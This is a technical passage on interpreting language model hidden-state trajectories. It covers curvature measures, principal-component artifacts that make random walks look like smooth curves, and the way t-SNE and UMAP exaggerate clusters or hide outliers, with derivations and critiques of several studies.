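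Xu and colleagues' measurements of human brain activity are an example of the second possibility. They estimated $a$ from each region's responses to spoken stories and converted it into an angle with the formula above. In one listener, the angle fell from 96.5 degrees in the auditory cortex to 92.7 in the prefrontal cortex, which corresponds to a rise in $a$ from about 0.78 to 0.91. Straightening here means that responses change more slowly in the prefrontal cortex. The drop of 40 degrees in WavLM is larger than the 30 degrees between independent states and a random walk, so a shift from independent states to smoother change cannot account for all of it.

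Gemma's path also became straighter when the model learned a pattern from the context. Hosseini and colleagues placed 36 words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. With up to 1,024 tokens of context, the model learned which words were neighbours, and its path over new five-word walks became straighter. When the model answered questions after a few examples, the path over the fixed template's tokens became straighter with each example, but the angles over the answers showed no consistent trend. With riddles, the path over the answers became less straight after eight examples. The path straightened when a sequence continued predictably, but the model could succeed at a task without this straightening.

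### Curvature and uncertainty

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether a trajectory's curvature correlates with uncertainty about the next token. They averaged the last three turning angles before each prediction and compared the result with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, so curvature accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. In Pythia, the correlation appeared after about 0.7% of training, as trajectories in the middle layers became straighter.

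To test for a causal effect, the researchers moved single states by a fifth of a step and recorded the changes in curvature and entropy. The two changes were reliably related when they moved a state along directions taken from the trajectory itself, most strongly in the plane of the last two steps. They were not reliably related when the moves were in random directions or along the main principal components of the layer's states.

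The experiment shows that the model responds to directions in which its states normally change from token to token. It is less certain that the model responds to curvature itself, because moving a state in that plane also changes its distance from the preceding states. The principal-component control may be weaker than it looks, since in a middle layer these components can mostly describe spike tokens and rogue dimensions.

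King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature. Entropy fell slightly while the prediction loss stayed about the same. Rewarding curvature raised entropy in two of three datasets. They evaluated only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction in both sets of models, so the averages do not describe all text.

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports almost no directional persistence between successive steps at the layer that predicts the next word, and interprets this as a fresh computation for each word. If the paper measures persistence as the cosine between successive steps, the baselines suggest a different reading, because states computed afresh would give about −0.5, while a value near 0 is typical of a random walk or of states that change slowly.

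A single unusual token can also produce local straightening. Suppose that independent states surround one spike state. The path nearly reverses at the spike, as in the earlier worked example, but it turns by only about 90 degrees at the states just before and after it, compared with the usual 120. If a study assigns each angle to the last of its three states, the spike token gets the 90-degree angle and looks like a straight stretch. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports straightening at the last word of a sentence, where a full stop could produce a spike. A spike would also produce a long step into the last word, but the step length peaked only after the sentence boundary. Checking the norms at the boundary would show whether a spike explains the straightening.

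### Do failing conversations reverse direction?

*Geometry of Divergence* measures the cosine between successive steps in conversations with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. In two tasks, the user reveals a mathematics or programming problem piece by piece. In the other two, from the τ-Bench benchmark, the model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. Each turn's state comes from a middle layer, at the last token of the user's input. The researchers interpret a negative cosine as a tendency to reverse the previous update.

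Most of the medians were negative, but typical values were probably closer to 0 than independent states would give, which is −0.5 if many coordinates contribute and at most −0.33 in any case. The study had the model reason at length before its next action when the cosine fell below a threshold, and the best thresholds lay between −0.10 and −0.20. If nearly all turns had been around −0.5, this rule would have triggered almost every time and performed like constant reasoning, which it did not. In the stationary model, a cosine of −0.20 corresponds to $a=0.6$ and −0.10 to $a=0.8$. Negative values of this size fit states that fluctuate around a mean and share much of their content with the previous turn.

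Failed conversations had a lower average cosine than successful ones in all six combinations of task and model, by 0.03 to 0.15. In the stationary model, this would mean that $a$ was lower by 0.06 to 0.30, so successive states in failed conversations resembled each other less. The two groups also had different mixes of turns. In the airline task, three consecutive replies to the user made up 23.6% of the three-turn sequences in failed conversations and 9.1% in successful ones. Changes in the type of input from turn to turn can alter the cosine without any change in how the model reasons.

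The researchers took one state per turn because failed conversations are longer and, they argue, longer paths are mechanically more curved. The average cosine of a stationary process does not depend on its length, so length is a smaller problem for this measure than for directness. But conversations still differ in their number of turns, so if the first few turns differ from later ones, longer conversations will have different averages from shorter ones.

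Their second measure, the variance slope, measures whether the spread of the states grows over turns. Its baseline is 0 for independent states, while for a random walk the expected variance grows by one sixth of the squared step length per turn. Successful conversations had higher slopes, yet the rule based on this measure triggers extra reasoning when the slope is above a threshold.

Average success on τ-Bench was 24.1% without extended reasoning and 39.6% when geometric triggers selected turns for it, with 11.2% fewer tokens. The 39.6% matches the average from taking the better of the two triggers in each setting, and the cosine trigger alone averaged 39.4%. Both triggers also include extended reasoning in the first two turns, which by itself reached 34.9%. The study does not compare the triggers with extra reasoning at randomly chosen turns, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain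 comes from the geometry.

One of the medians, a cosine of +0.127 in successful programming conversations, is outside the range of all the undirected paths above. The positive value means that successive updates tended to point the same way. Requirements that accumulate steadily as the user reveals more of the problem could produce this drift.

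## Why do principal-component plots turn random trajectories into smooth curves?

The first two principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions trace a smooth parabola and explain 76% of its variance. Every such walk gives the same parabola, so the curve doesn't show where a particular walk went. PCA ranks directions by variance, and slow changes account for more of the variance than fast ones, so the first components follow the slowest changes in the path.

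*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves this result for random walks and uses it to interpret plots of a neural network's weights during training. Earlier plots had shown most of the variance of the weights in two components, which readers could easily take as a sign that training follows a simple path. The proof is about random walks in general, so it is also relevant to hidden states that change slowly enough from token to token.

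### From random steps to cosines

Take a walk of $n$ states in $d$ dimensions, in which each state is the previous one plus an independent random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1}+\xi_t$$

The steps have mean zero and an average squared length of 1. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the states and $R$ the matrix whose rows are the steps. If $S$ is the matrix that subtracts the previous row from each row, then $SX=R$, so $X=S^{-1}R$.

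PCA normally works with the covariance matrix, which has $d$ rows and columns. The $n\times n$ matrix of dot products between the centred states has the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from a constant factor. Each of its eigenvectors is a list of $n$ numbers, one per token, and these numbers are (up to scale) the values of one principal component over time. They are exactly what a plot of the trajectory shows. Writing $C$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean state, we get

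$$G = C\,S^{-1}\,R R^\top S^{-\top} C$$

The randomness is all in $RR^\top$, whose entries are the dot products between steps. A step's dot product with itself is about 1. Two different steps are nearly at right angles, with a typical dot product of 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. If there are many more dimensions than steps, $RR^\top$ is therefore almost the identity matrix, which leaves

$$G \approx C\,S^{-1}S^{-\top}C$$

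This expression no longer contains any random quantity, so two unrelated walks of the same length give the same matrix and therefore the same plot, except that PCA may flip an axis.

The last step is to find the eigenvectors of $G$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use a theorem about large banded matrices, which for long walks behave like circulant matrices, and the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always waves. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, had derived the same spectrum a year earlier for the evolution of influenza viruses, and their version is exact for any length. Apart from the constant pattern, which centring removes, the inverse of $G$ is

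$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&&&\\-1&2&-1&&\\&\ddots&\ddots&\ddots&\\&&-1&2&-1\\&&&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to a pattern $u_t$ over time, the middle rows of $L$ compute $2u_t-u_{t-1}-u_{t+1}$. Now try $u_t=\cos\big(\pi k(t-\tfrac12)/n\big)$. The addition formula for cosines gives $u_{t-1}+u_{t+1}=2\cos(\pi k/n)\,u_t$, so $L$ just multiplies the pattern by $2-2\cos(\pi k/n)$. The shift of one half makes the first and last rows work as well. The cosines are therefore the eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues of $G$ are the reciprocals:

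$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The number $2-2\cos(\pi k/n)$ is also the sum of the squared changes from token to token in the pattern, if we scale the pattern to unit length. A random walk therefore has the most variance along the patterns that change least. The smoothest pattern with mean zero is half a cosine wave, so it becomes the first component.

The squares of the whole numbers satisfy $\sum 1/k^2=\pi^2/6$, so the total is $n^2/6$ and component $k$ explains

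$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. This is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Twelve components explain 95%. Both papers put the first two components together at about 80%, but the formula gives 76%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also divide by the total for uncentred states, which would give shares that add up to only a third, and then fix the formula by requiring the shares to add up to 1. The centred total of Moore and Ahmed, $(n^2-1)/6$, gives the formula directly.

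The result does not depend on $n$ or $d$. This affects measures that count components, such as the local version of Anderson's $d_{95}$, which uses all the states of one trajectory. A long random walk needs about 12 components to explain 95% of its variance, whether the space has 4,096 dimensions or 8,192. A low count can therefore occur because the states change slowly, even if they can move in any direction.

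### How general the result is

The steps can have any distribution with finite variance, as long as the variance is spread over many more directions than there are steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the predicted cosines for the first five components mostly differed from the simulated ones by less than the width of the plotted line. A walk of 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions, with a random covariance matrix for the steps, still followed the curves but with visible noise.

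When a random walk has fewer dimensions, the first component's share of the variance changes less than the shape of the projected curve. Moore and Ahmed found in simulations that this share stays close to 60% on average for a walk in ten dimensions, though it varies more from walk to walk. The regular parabola appears in a 100-dimensional walk but not in a two-dimensional one.

Rogue dimensions can bring a trajectory closer to the low-dimensional case, even in a model with thousands of coordinates. If one coordinate supplies 93% of the squared length of every step, dot products between steps are far from zero, and the first component mostly follows that coordinate's random movement. The plot then looks irregular, although the first component explains more of the variance than in the theorem.

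Adding momentum or drift makes the random walk more like a directed path. With momentum, each step keeps a fraction of the previous one. The components are still cosines, and for long walks their shares of the variance approach the same values as without momentum. With drift, the steps have a constant mean. The first component then lies along the drift, and the others behave as in a plain random walk. A drift of one tenth of the random step length contributes as much variance as the random steps after about 200 tokens and ten times as much after 2,000.

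Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the training path of ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, resembled a random walk except in its first component. That component explained far more than the 61% of variance expected for a random walk, particularly near the end of training. For hidden states, a first component well above 61% is weaker evidence of drift, because a single spike token can also produce it.

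### What the plots look like

Component $k$ has the value

$$z_k(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

at step $t$, and its amplitude falls as $1/k$. Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that a point draws when its horizontal and vertical positions each follow a cosine of their own frequency. The table gives the shapes for the first three components.

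| Components | Shape | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Parabola | A detour that turns back at the halfway point |
| 1 and 3 | S-shaped curve | A path with three phases |
| 2 and 3 | Loop that crosses itself once | A return to an earlier state |

These events happen only in the plot. The loop crosses itself at the states one sixth and five sixths of the way along the walk. In a walk of 1,000 steps, those states are 667 steps apart, and the distance between them in the full space is $\sqrt{667}$, or about 26 step lengths. The plot puts them at the same point because it omits the components that separate them.

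The apparent speed is also misleading. All the steps in the walk have about the same length, but a cosine changes slowly near its peaks, so the points bunch up at both ends in a plot of the first two components. The trajectory seems to start slowly and slow down again at the end, as it might if the model were converging on an answer.

The artifact also affects measures computed after the projection. The parabola has a directness of 0.68 regardless of the number of steps, whereas the walk has a directness of 0.03 after 1,000 steps. The parabola's turning angles are close to 0 degrees, compared with 90 for the walk in the full space. Some analyses reduce the states to a few components to save memory or remove noise, and then measure the path. For a slowly changing trajectory, they would mostly be measuring the cosines.

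### When the curve fades

A random walk never forgets its past, but hidden states do. The mean-reverting process of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describes the range between the two:

$$x_t=(1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1}+\xi_t$$

With $\alpha=0$ it is a random walk, and with $\alpha=1$ the states are independent. Once the process has settled, the correlation between neighbouring states is $a=1-\alpha$, as in the stationary process used for turning angles. The components remain roughly wave-shaped, with eigenvalues

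$$\lambda_k\approx\frac{1}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)\,\pi^2k^2/n^2}$$

(The published formula has $2\pi k/n$ instead of $\pi k/n$, so it does not reduce to the random-walk result when $\alpha=0$.) For small $k$, the first term in the denominator dominates, and these components each explain about the same variance. Beyond roughly $k=\alpha n/\pi$, the second term dominates, and the variance falls as $1/k^2$. The parabola therefore appears only if $\alpha n$ is small, meaning that the states stay correlated over much of the trajectory.

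For 1,000 states and many more coordinates than states, the process has these approximate values:

| Correlation $a$ between neighbouring states | Variance explained by the first component | Components for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random walk) | 61% | 12 |
| 0.999 | 52% | 15 |
| 0.99 | 19% | 50 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 380 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 850 |
| 0 (independent states) | 0.1% | 950 |

A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring states falls to 0.005 over 50 tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens contains many nearly unrelated stretches. In simulations with 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw almost the same curves at $\alpha=0.0001$ as for a random walk. The curves began to deviate visibly at $\alpha=0.001$ and were unrecognizable at $\alpha=0.1$. When many components explain nearly the same variance, chance determines their order, and a plot of the first two looks like a scribble.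 A finite sample of independent states never shows a perfectly flat spectrum, because PCA sorts the chance differences in variance from largest to smallest.

The average turning angle gives a first estimate of where a trajectory lies in this range. Anderson's average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps corresponds to $a=0.2$ in the stationary process. If that value described every coordinate, his trajectories would have nearly flat spectra, and their principal-component plots would show no smooth curves.

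But one value rarely fits all coordinates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that if some directions are pulled towards the mean less strongly than others, the directions with the weakest pull dominate the PCA after enough steps, even if there are few of them. Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, of which 100 are slow ($a=0.999$) and the others fast ($a=0.5$), all with random steps of the same size. Over 1,000 tokens, the slow coordinates contribute 71% of the variance but only 2% of the average squared step length. The turning angle would be about 104 degrees, which is typical of weakly correlated states, but the first components would still follow slow, roughly cosine-shaped curves.

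Hidden states plausibly have both slow and fast coordinates, since the topic of a text changes slowly and the current word changes with every token. The same trajectory can therefore have a smooth PCA plot, which shows the slow part, and a large turning angle, which mostly reflects the fast part.

### Fitting on one half and projecting the other

The steps in the second half of a random walk are independent of the directions the first half took. As a test, Moore and Ahmed fitted PCA to the first half of a walk in 100 dimensions and projected the second half onto the same components. The first component explained most of the variance in the first half, but it lost most of this advantage in the second half.

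The second half is also a random walk, so its variance along any fixed direction is still erratic. Cutting it into pieces of 25 steps and averaging the variances within the pieces gave a better estimate, in which all components had roughly equal variance. The method also worked on a walk whose steps were ten times longer in 14 of the 100 dimensions. The components fitted to the first half again put most of the variance in one dimension, but the averaged variances from the second half were clearly higher in 14 dimensions than in the rest.

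One can easily run the same test on hidden states by fitting the components to the first 500 tokens and projecting the next 500 onto them. If the leading components explain much less variance in the held-out half, they describe the chance path of the first half. If they explain about as much, the directions are stable but may still be unrelated to reasoning, since a rogue dimension with high variance throughout the text would also pass the test.

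The held-out tokens have to be consecutive. If a researcher fits PCA to every second token, each held-out state lies between two fitted ones and is similar to both, so the projection succeeds even for a random walk. Other researchers had mapped the evolution of H3N2 influenza in two dimensions, using laboratory measurements of how well antibodies against one strain recognize another. The map predicted held-out measurements well, and adding dimensions did not improve it. Moore and Ahmed simulated a random walk in 100 dimensions, held out a random 10% of the distances, and found that two dimensions were again enough to predict them.

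They also proposed a test that needs no projection. In a high-dimensional random walk, the squared distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. A mean-reverting process and a path with drift depart from this line in opposite ways:

| Process | Average squared distance between states $s$ tokens apart |
|---|---|
| Random walk with step length 1 | $s$ |
| Stationary process with variance $V$ | $2V(1-a^s)$, which levels off |
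| Random walk with drift $\delta$ per token | $s+\delta^2s^2$, which curves upwards |

Plotting squared distance in all coordinates against the gap between tokens shows whether a smooth PCA curve could come from a random walk. For influenza, the points lay close to a straight line. Chance makes the line much more uneven in a walk with few dimensions, and Moore and Ahmed concluded from 10,000 simulated walks per dimension that the influenza walk was unlikely to have fewer than ten dimensions. In hidden states, a rogue dimension would also dominate the squared distances, so the test works best when the leading coordinates are examined separately.

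### Waves in other smooth data

Random walks are one case of a wider problem. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from non-oscillating signals if the signals are smooth or shifted in time relative to each other. Dyer and Kording's commentary on the paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), compares PCA in these cases to a filter that keeps only low frequencies. Different signals can have similar low-frequency parts, so very different datasets can give similar components. The commentary adds that a method designed to find rotations in recordings of brain activity has found them in data that contain none.

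The effect of time shifts has a short derivation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has its own strength $a_i$ and a small delay or advance $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

Without the shifts, a single component would describe all the neurons. The shifts add a second component shaped like the derivative of the first, and the next term of the expansion adds a third shaped like the second derivative. One signal therefore looks like several successive processes. In a simulation in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, the first two components of such neurons form a horseshoe when plotted against each other.

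In the neuroscience data, the time shifts arise partly because researchers pool neurons recorded in different sessions. The coordinates of a hidden state all come from the same token, so any shifts between them would have to come from the model. Some coordinates might respond to a newline immediately and others a few tokens later. The second component would then reflect differences in the timing of one real response, not a second process.

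Layer trajectories meet the conditions of the random-walk theorem more closely than token trajectories do. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so a layer trajectory is a running sum. If the updates were unrelated to each other and equal in length, the trajectory would be a random walk with a few dozen steps in thousands of dimensions.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's state before each attention and feed-forward step of Llama 3.1 8B, which gives 64 points per text. They report that the path through these points is curved in two-dimensional projections and behaves like an attractor in the lower layers. They also found that a coordinate's values at successive points correlate above 0.8 from the earliest layers onwards, which they call unexpected because the architecture doesn't tie particular coordinates to particular meanings.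 But a running sum has this continuity in any coordinate system, because each update changes only part of the total. Without a comparison to a random walk with the same step lengths, the curve is weak evidence of any special dynamics.

Their analysis of single coordinates has a similar gap. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change from layer to layer and counted about 10.7 rotations on average, compared with about zero after shuffling the order of the layers. In such a plot, a smooth series that rises and falls always circles clockwise, because its value moves right when the rate is positive and left when the rate is negative. Shuffling destroys the smoothness, so this control cannot distinguish a genuine orbit from ordinary smooth fluctuation.

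Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) took this warning into account in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from up to 16 examples, and varied the number of rules in the training data between runs. A model can either learn a general method that works for any rule or memorize the rules it has seen. The researchers treated each saved checkpoint's predictions as one point and ran PCA on the paths of all the runs together. With an intermediate number of rules, the path bent towards the general method and then turned back towards memorization.

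Carroll and colleagues note that turning points like this can come from PCA alone. They trust theirs only because it agrees with a measurement made without PCA, the models' error on new rules. That error fell to a minimum and then rose again, as it should if a model first generalizes and then memorizes. Comparing runs also helps, because models trained on few rules went straight to memorization and those trained on very many went straight to the general method. An artifact of smoothness alone should bend all the paths in much the same way. The first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, so the plot leaves out most of what changed during training.

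### Choices that make a plot smoother

Several common steps in preparing a plot add smoothness that the recorded states do not have.

Averaging over texts shrinks the variation that differs between them, so the variation that depends on position stands out. If position accounts for 1% of the variance of single states and the rest is independent between texts, averaging 128 texts reduces the remaining 99% to about 0.8% of the original variance. Position then accounts for 56% of the variance in the plot. The averaged trajectory may not resemble that of any individual text.

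Neighbouring running means are similar because they average mostly the same states. The mean over a sliding window of 50 tokens has a correlation of 0.98 with the mean one token later, even if the states are independent. For the mean of all tokens so far, the correlation between successive values is $\sqrt{t/(t+1)}$, which is 0.995 at the hundredth token.

PCA without centring gives different components with different shares. For a random walk that starts at the origin, the first component accounts for 81% of the squared size, instead of 61% with centring, and the second accounts for 9%. A large offset shared by all points also increases the first component's share, because the first axis then points mostly along the offset.

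Scaling the states to unit length can bend a straight path. For example, if a state moves in a straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(1,3)$ in equal steps, the scaled state follows an arc of the unit circle, and its steps get shorter along the way.

The model computes no states between two tokens, so lines between successive points suggest a continuous path that does not exist. Lines also make it harder to see how the points scatter around the curve. Unconnected points coloured by token position show the same order and leave the scatter visible.

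### The case of GPT-2 and LLaMA

The visualizations by Ning and colleagues combine most of these choices. They ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from old books, and LLaMA-7B on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, in each case the longest input the model accepts. They say they used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but they number the layers from 0 to 11, which matches the smallest version. For LLaMA, they first used PCA to reduce the states from 4,096 to 512 dimensions.

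Most of the paper's plots leave out the first token because its extreme norm would hide the structure of the other states. This is a sensible choice for a plot, though it removes part of what the model computes. The plots about position keep the first token but scale every state to unit length so that the first token's norm does not dominate. An appendix repeats these plots without the first token and without scaling. The GPT-2 plots look almost the same either way, and the LLaMA plots are slightly clearer with scaling.

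For the position plots, they also averaged the states over all passages and over the middle layers (2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMA), then fitted an uncentred PCA with six components and plotted all 15 pairs of components. In GPT-2, every pair shows a regular wave.

GPT-2's wave is a property of the model and comes from its learned position vectors, which can be inspected directly in the weights. Earlier work had already described these vectors as a kind of helix in many dimensions. Averaging over 128 passages removes most of the effect of the words and leaves the effect of position, so the plot shows the position vectors after they have passed through several layers. The same wave would appear whatever the text was about, but a reader who saw it in a plot of reasoning text could mistake it for stages of an argument.

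The components can help distinguish the wave from the random-walk artifact. A helix needs at least two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a period apart, that together trace a circle. In a random walk, each component has a different frequency, so no pair traces a circle. However, PCA produces wave-like components from any set of vectors that changes gradually with position, so the GPT-2 plots alone are weaker evidence for a helix than the weights.

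LLaMA uses rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head by an angle that depends on the token's position, instead of adding position vectors. In its plots, a long tail of early positions leads into a dense cloud of later positions. The tail appears in the first few components but not in later pairs. Ning and colleagues could not determine whether the tail comes from the rotary encoding, from attention outputs that become more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows, or from both.

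The second explanation matches the slowdown of a running mean. If a head averages over all $t$ earlier tokens, its output's distance from the long-run average shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$. The first few dozen positions would then be spread out and the later ones crowded together, even for meaningless text. Running LLaMA on the same passages with their tokens shuffled would help test this, because shuffling destroys the meaning but keeps the averaging and the position encoding. If the tail remained, it could not depend on the passages' meaning.

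Averaging also affects their finding that the updates that attention and feed-forward networks add to the residual stream occupy separate regions. Each point in their PCA plots is an average over all 128 passages. If the updates vary independently between passages, this averaging makes the spread within each region about eleven times smaller and leaves the distance between the regions unchanged, so two groups of updates that overlap heavily can look completely separate. UMAP plots of individual updates also separate the two kinds, but UMAP has distortions of its own. A direct check would be to train a linear classifier on individual updates from some passages and test whether it can distinguish attention from feed-forward updates in the others.

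## When do t-SNE and UMAP show clusters that are not in the states?

t-SNE and UMAP can draw two well-separated clusters from states whose distances differ by less than a tenth of a percent. Both algorithms turn distances into weights between neighbours. The weights record which states are nearest to each other, but not how large the gap between two groups is compared with the distances inside them. Trajectories add another source of false clusters. A state's nearest neighbours are often the states just before and after it, so every text can form its own island.

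### From distances to neighbour weights

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, and McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP in 2018. Unlike PCA, both methods move the points freely around the plane, so the plot's axes have no meaning.

t-SNE first computes how strongly state $i$ is tied to every other state $j$:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

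The weights of each state add up to 1. The algorithm sets a separate scale $\sigma_i$ for each state so that the entropy of its weights equals the logarithm of the perplexity, a number the user chooses. Perplexity works like an effective number of neighbours, so at a perplexity of 30 the weights are as spread out as equal weights on 30 other states. The algorithm then averages the weights in the two directions and divides by the number of states $n$, which gives $P_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

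Points $y_i$ in the plane get weights from a different formula:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE moves the points by gradient descent to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$. The function $1/(1+r^2)$ falls off slowly with distance, so moderately distant states can end up far apart in the plane. This makes room for points that would otherwise crowd together, because a plane has much less space than thousands of dimensions.

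UMAP gives weights only to the $k$ nearest neighbours of each state. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two states and $r_i$ is the distance from state $i$ to its nearest neighbour, then

$$v_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-r_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ makes the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is. UMAP combines the two directions as $v_{ij}=v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$. It then arranges the points $y_i$ in the plane to make the weights $1/(1+A\|y_i-y_j\|^{2B})$ match $v_{ij}$, where the chosen minimum spacing of the points determines the constants $A$ and $B$.

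### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of $p_{j|i}$ and each term of its denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. The factor cancels, so the weights and the plot stay the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) build most of the results in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* on this property, which Lee and Verleysen had also studied.

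The table compares three datasets at a perplexity of 30, each made of two groups of 20 states. In each dataset, all distances within a group are equal, and so are all distances between the groups. The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. Here it is $(b-a)/b$, where $a$ is the distance within a group and $b$ the distance between groups, and it ranges from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfectly tight groups.

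| Squared distance within groups | Squared distance between groups | Silhouette score of the states | t-SNE weight on a state in the same group | t-SNE weight on a state in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| 1,001 | 1,002 | 0.0005 | 0.044 | 0.008 |

In the last dataset, states in different groups are only 0.05% farther apart than states in the same group. In the best possible t-SNE plot, which is identical for all three datasets, each group shrinks to a single point, the two points lie about 2.1 units apart, and the silhouette score is 1.

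UMAP subtracts the nearest distance $r_i$, so its weights do not change if every distance grows by the same amount. Adding $C$ to the squared distances has a similar effect if $C$ is large, because

$$\sqrt{d^2+C}\approx\sqrt C+\frac{d^2}{2\sqrt C}$$

UMAP subtracts the nearest distance, which removes $\sqrt C$, and its choice of $\sigma_i$ compensates for the division by $2\sqrt C$. The weights therefore approach a fixed limit as $C$ grows, and groups stay visible at any $C$. This fits a test by Bergam and colleagues, in which UMAP drew the same clusters before and after such a change but put them in different places.

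### Why hidden states are exposed

Suppose a state has 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1. The squared distance between two states averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of 181, about 2%. t-SNE and UMAP remove most of the distance that all pairs share, so differences of a few percent determine the plot.

If the states are split into two groups whose means are 30 units apart, the average squared distance between states in different groups rises to 9,092, five standard deviations above the average within a group. Nearly all of a state's closest neighbours then belong to its own group, so t-SNE should draw two separate islands. The groups are real, and a linear classifier could tell them apart perfectly, but the empty space between the islands would lead a reader to overestimate how far apart the groups are. States in different groups are only about 5% farther apart than states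 in the same group, and the difference between the groups accounts for only 5% of the variance.

t-SNE ignores any amount that is added equally to all the squared distances. This can be useful, because random noise spread over many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to each one. Bergam and colleagues drew samples from a mixture of two Gaussians in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became nearly equal as the number of dimensions grew, but t-SNE kept showing the two groups. t-SNE is therefore good at detecting weak groups but unsuitable for measuring how strong they are.

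Real hidden states have correlated coordinates, so their distances vary more than in this example. When a rogue dimension accounts for 93% of the squared distance, the distances are far from equal, but each state's neighbours are mostly those with similar values in that coordinate. The common offset does not affect t-SNE or UMAP when they use Euclidean distances.

### What a plot cannot rule out

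Bergam and colleagues used the cancellation to prove a general theorem. For any dataset, any division of it into groups and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible final plots for both datasets at every perplexity. They built such an impostor dataset for a set of 2,638 single cells with 50 measurements each. The two t-SNE plots were nearly indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor were much weaker. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so the plot still correctly showed which cells were closest to each other.

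A second theorem shows that t-SNE can be unstable. Any two plots it can produce can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Starting from 200 equidistant points, the researchers changed the distances by about 1% and obtained strikingly different plots. They chose the changes to produce particular plots, so random errors of 1% would not produce any given pattern. But when distances are nearly equal, very small differences determine the plot's shape.

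The paper opens with three examples of misleading plots:

- t-SNE drew two clear clusters from points whose distances were almost uniform.
- It drew one shapeless cloud from two clear clusters and a single badly placed extra point.
- It drew two neat clusters from a dataset in which a third of the points were outliers.

The extra point in the second kind of example sits at the mean of the data. In high dimensions, the mean is closer to every point than the other points are, at about half the squared distance. It becomes every point's nearest neighbour and pulls the two groups together. One such point was enough to merge 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could change its clusters considerably. In trajectory plots that show an average path, adding the averaged states to the data before running t-SNE can change the layout of all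 the other states.

### Hidden outliers

t-SNE cannot draw an extreme outlier. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the empty strip between it and all the other points. In any finished t-SNE plot with many points, this strip is at most about 3.3 times as wide as the rest of the plot (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit across). In their experiments it was rarely more than 0.2 times as wide.

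In t-SNE, the weights $p_{j|i}$ of each state $i$ add up to 1, even if the state is far from all the others. After averaging, its total weight is at least $1/(2n)$. In the plane, a point's total weight shrinks as the point moves away from the others. If it moves too far, this total falls below the state's original weight, and the gradient pulls the point back.

In a set of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA mostly separated the fraudulent ones from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP also hid outliers, tending to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often put them at the edge.

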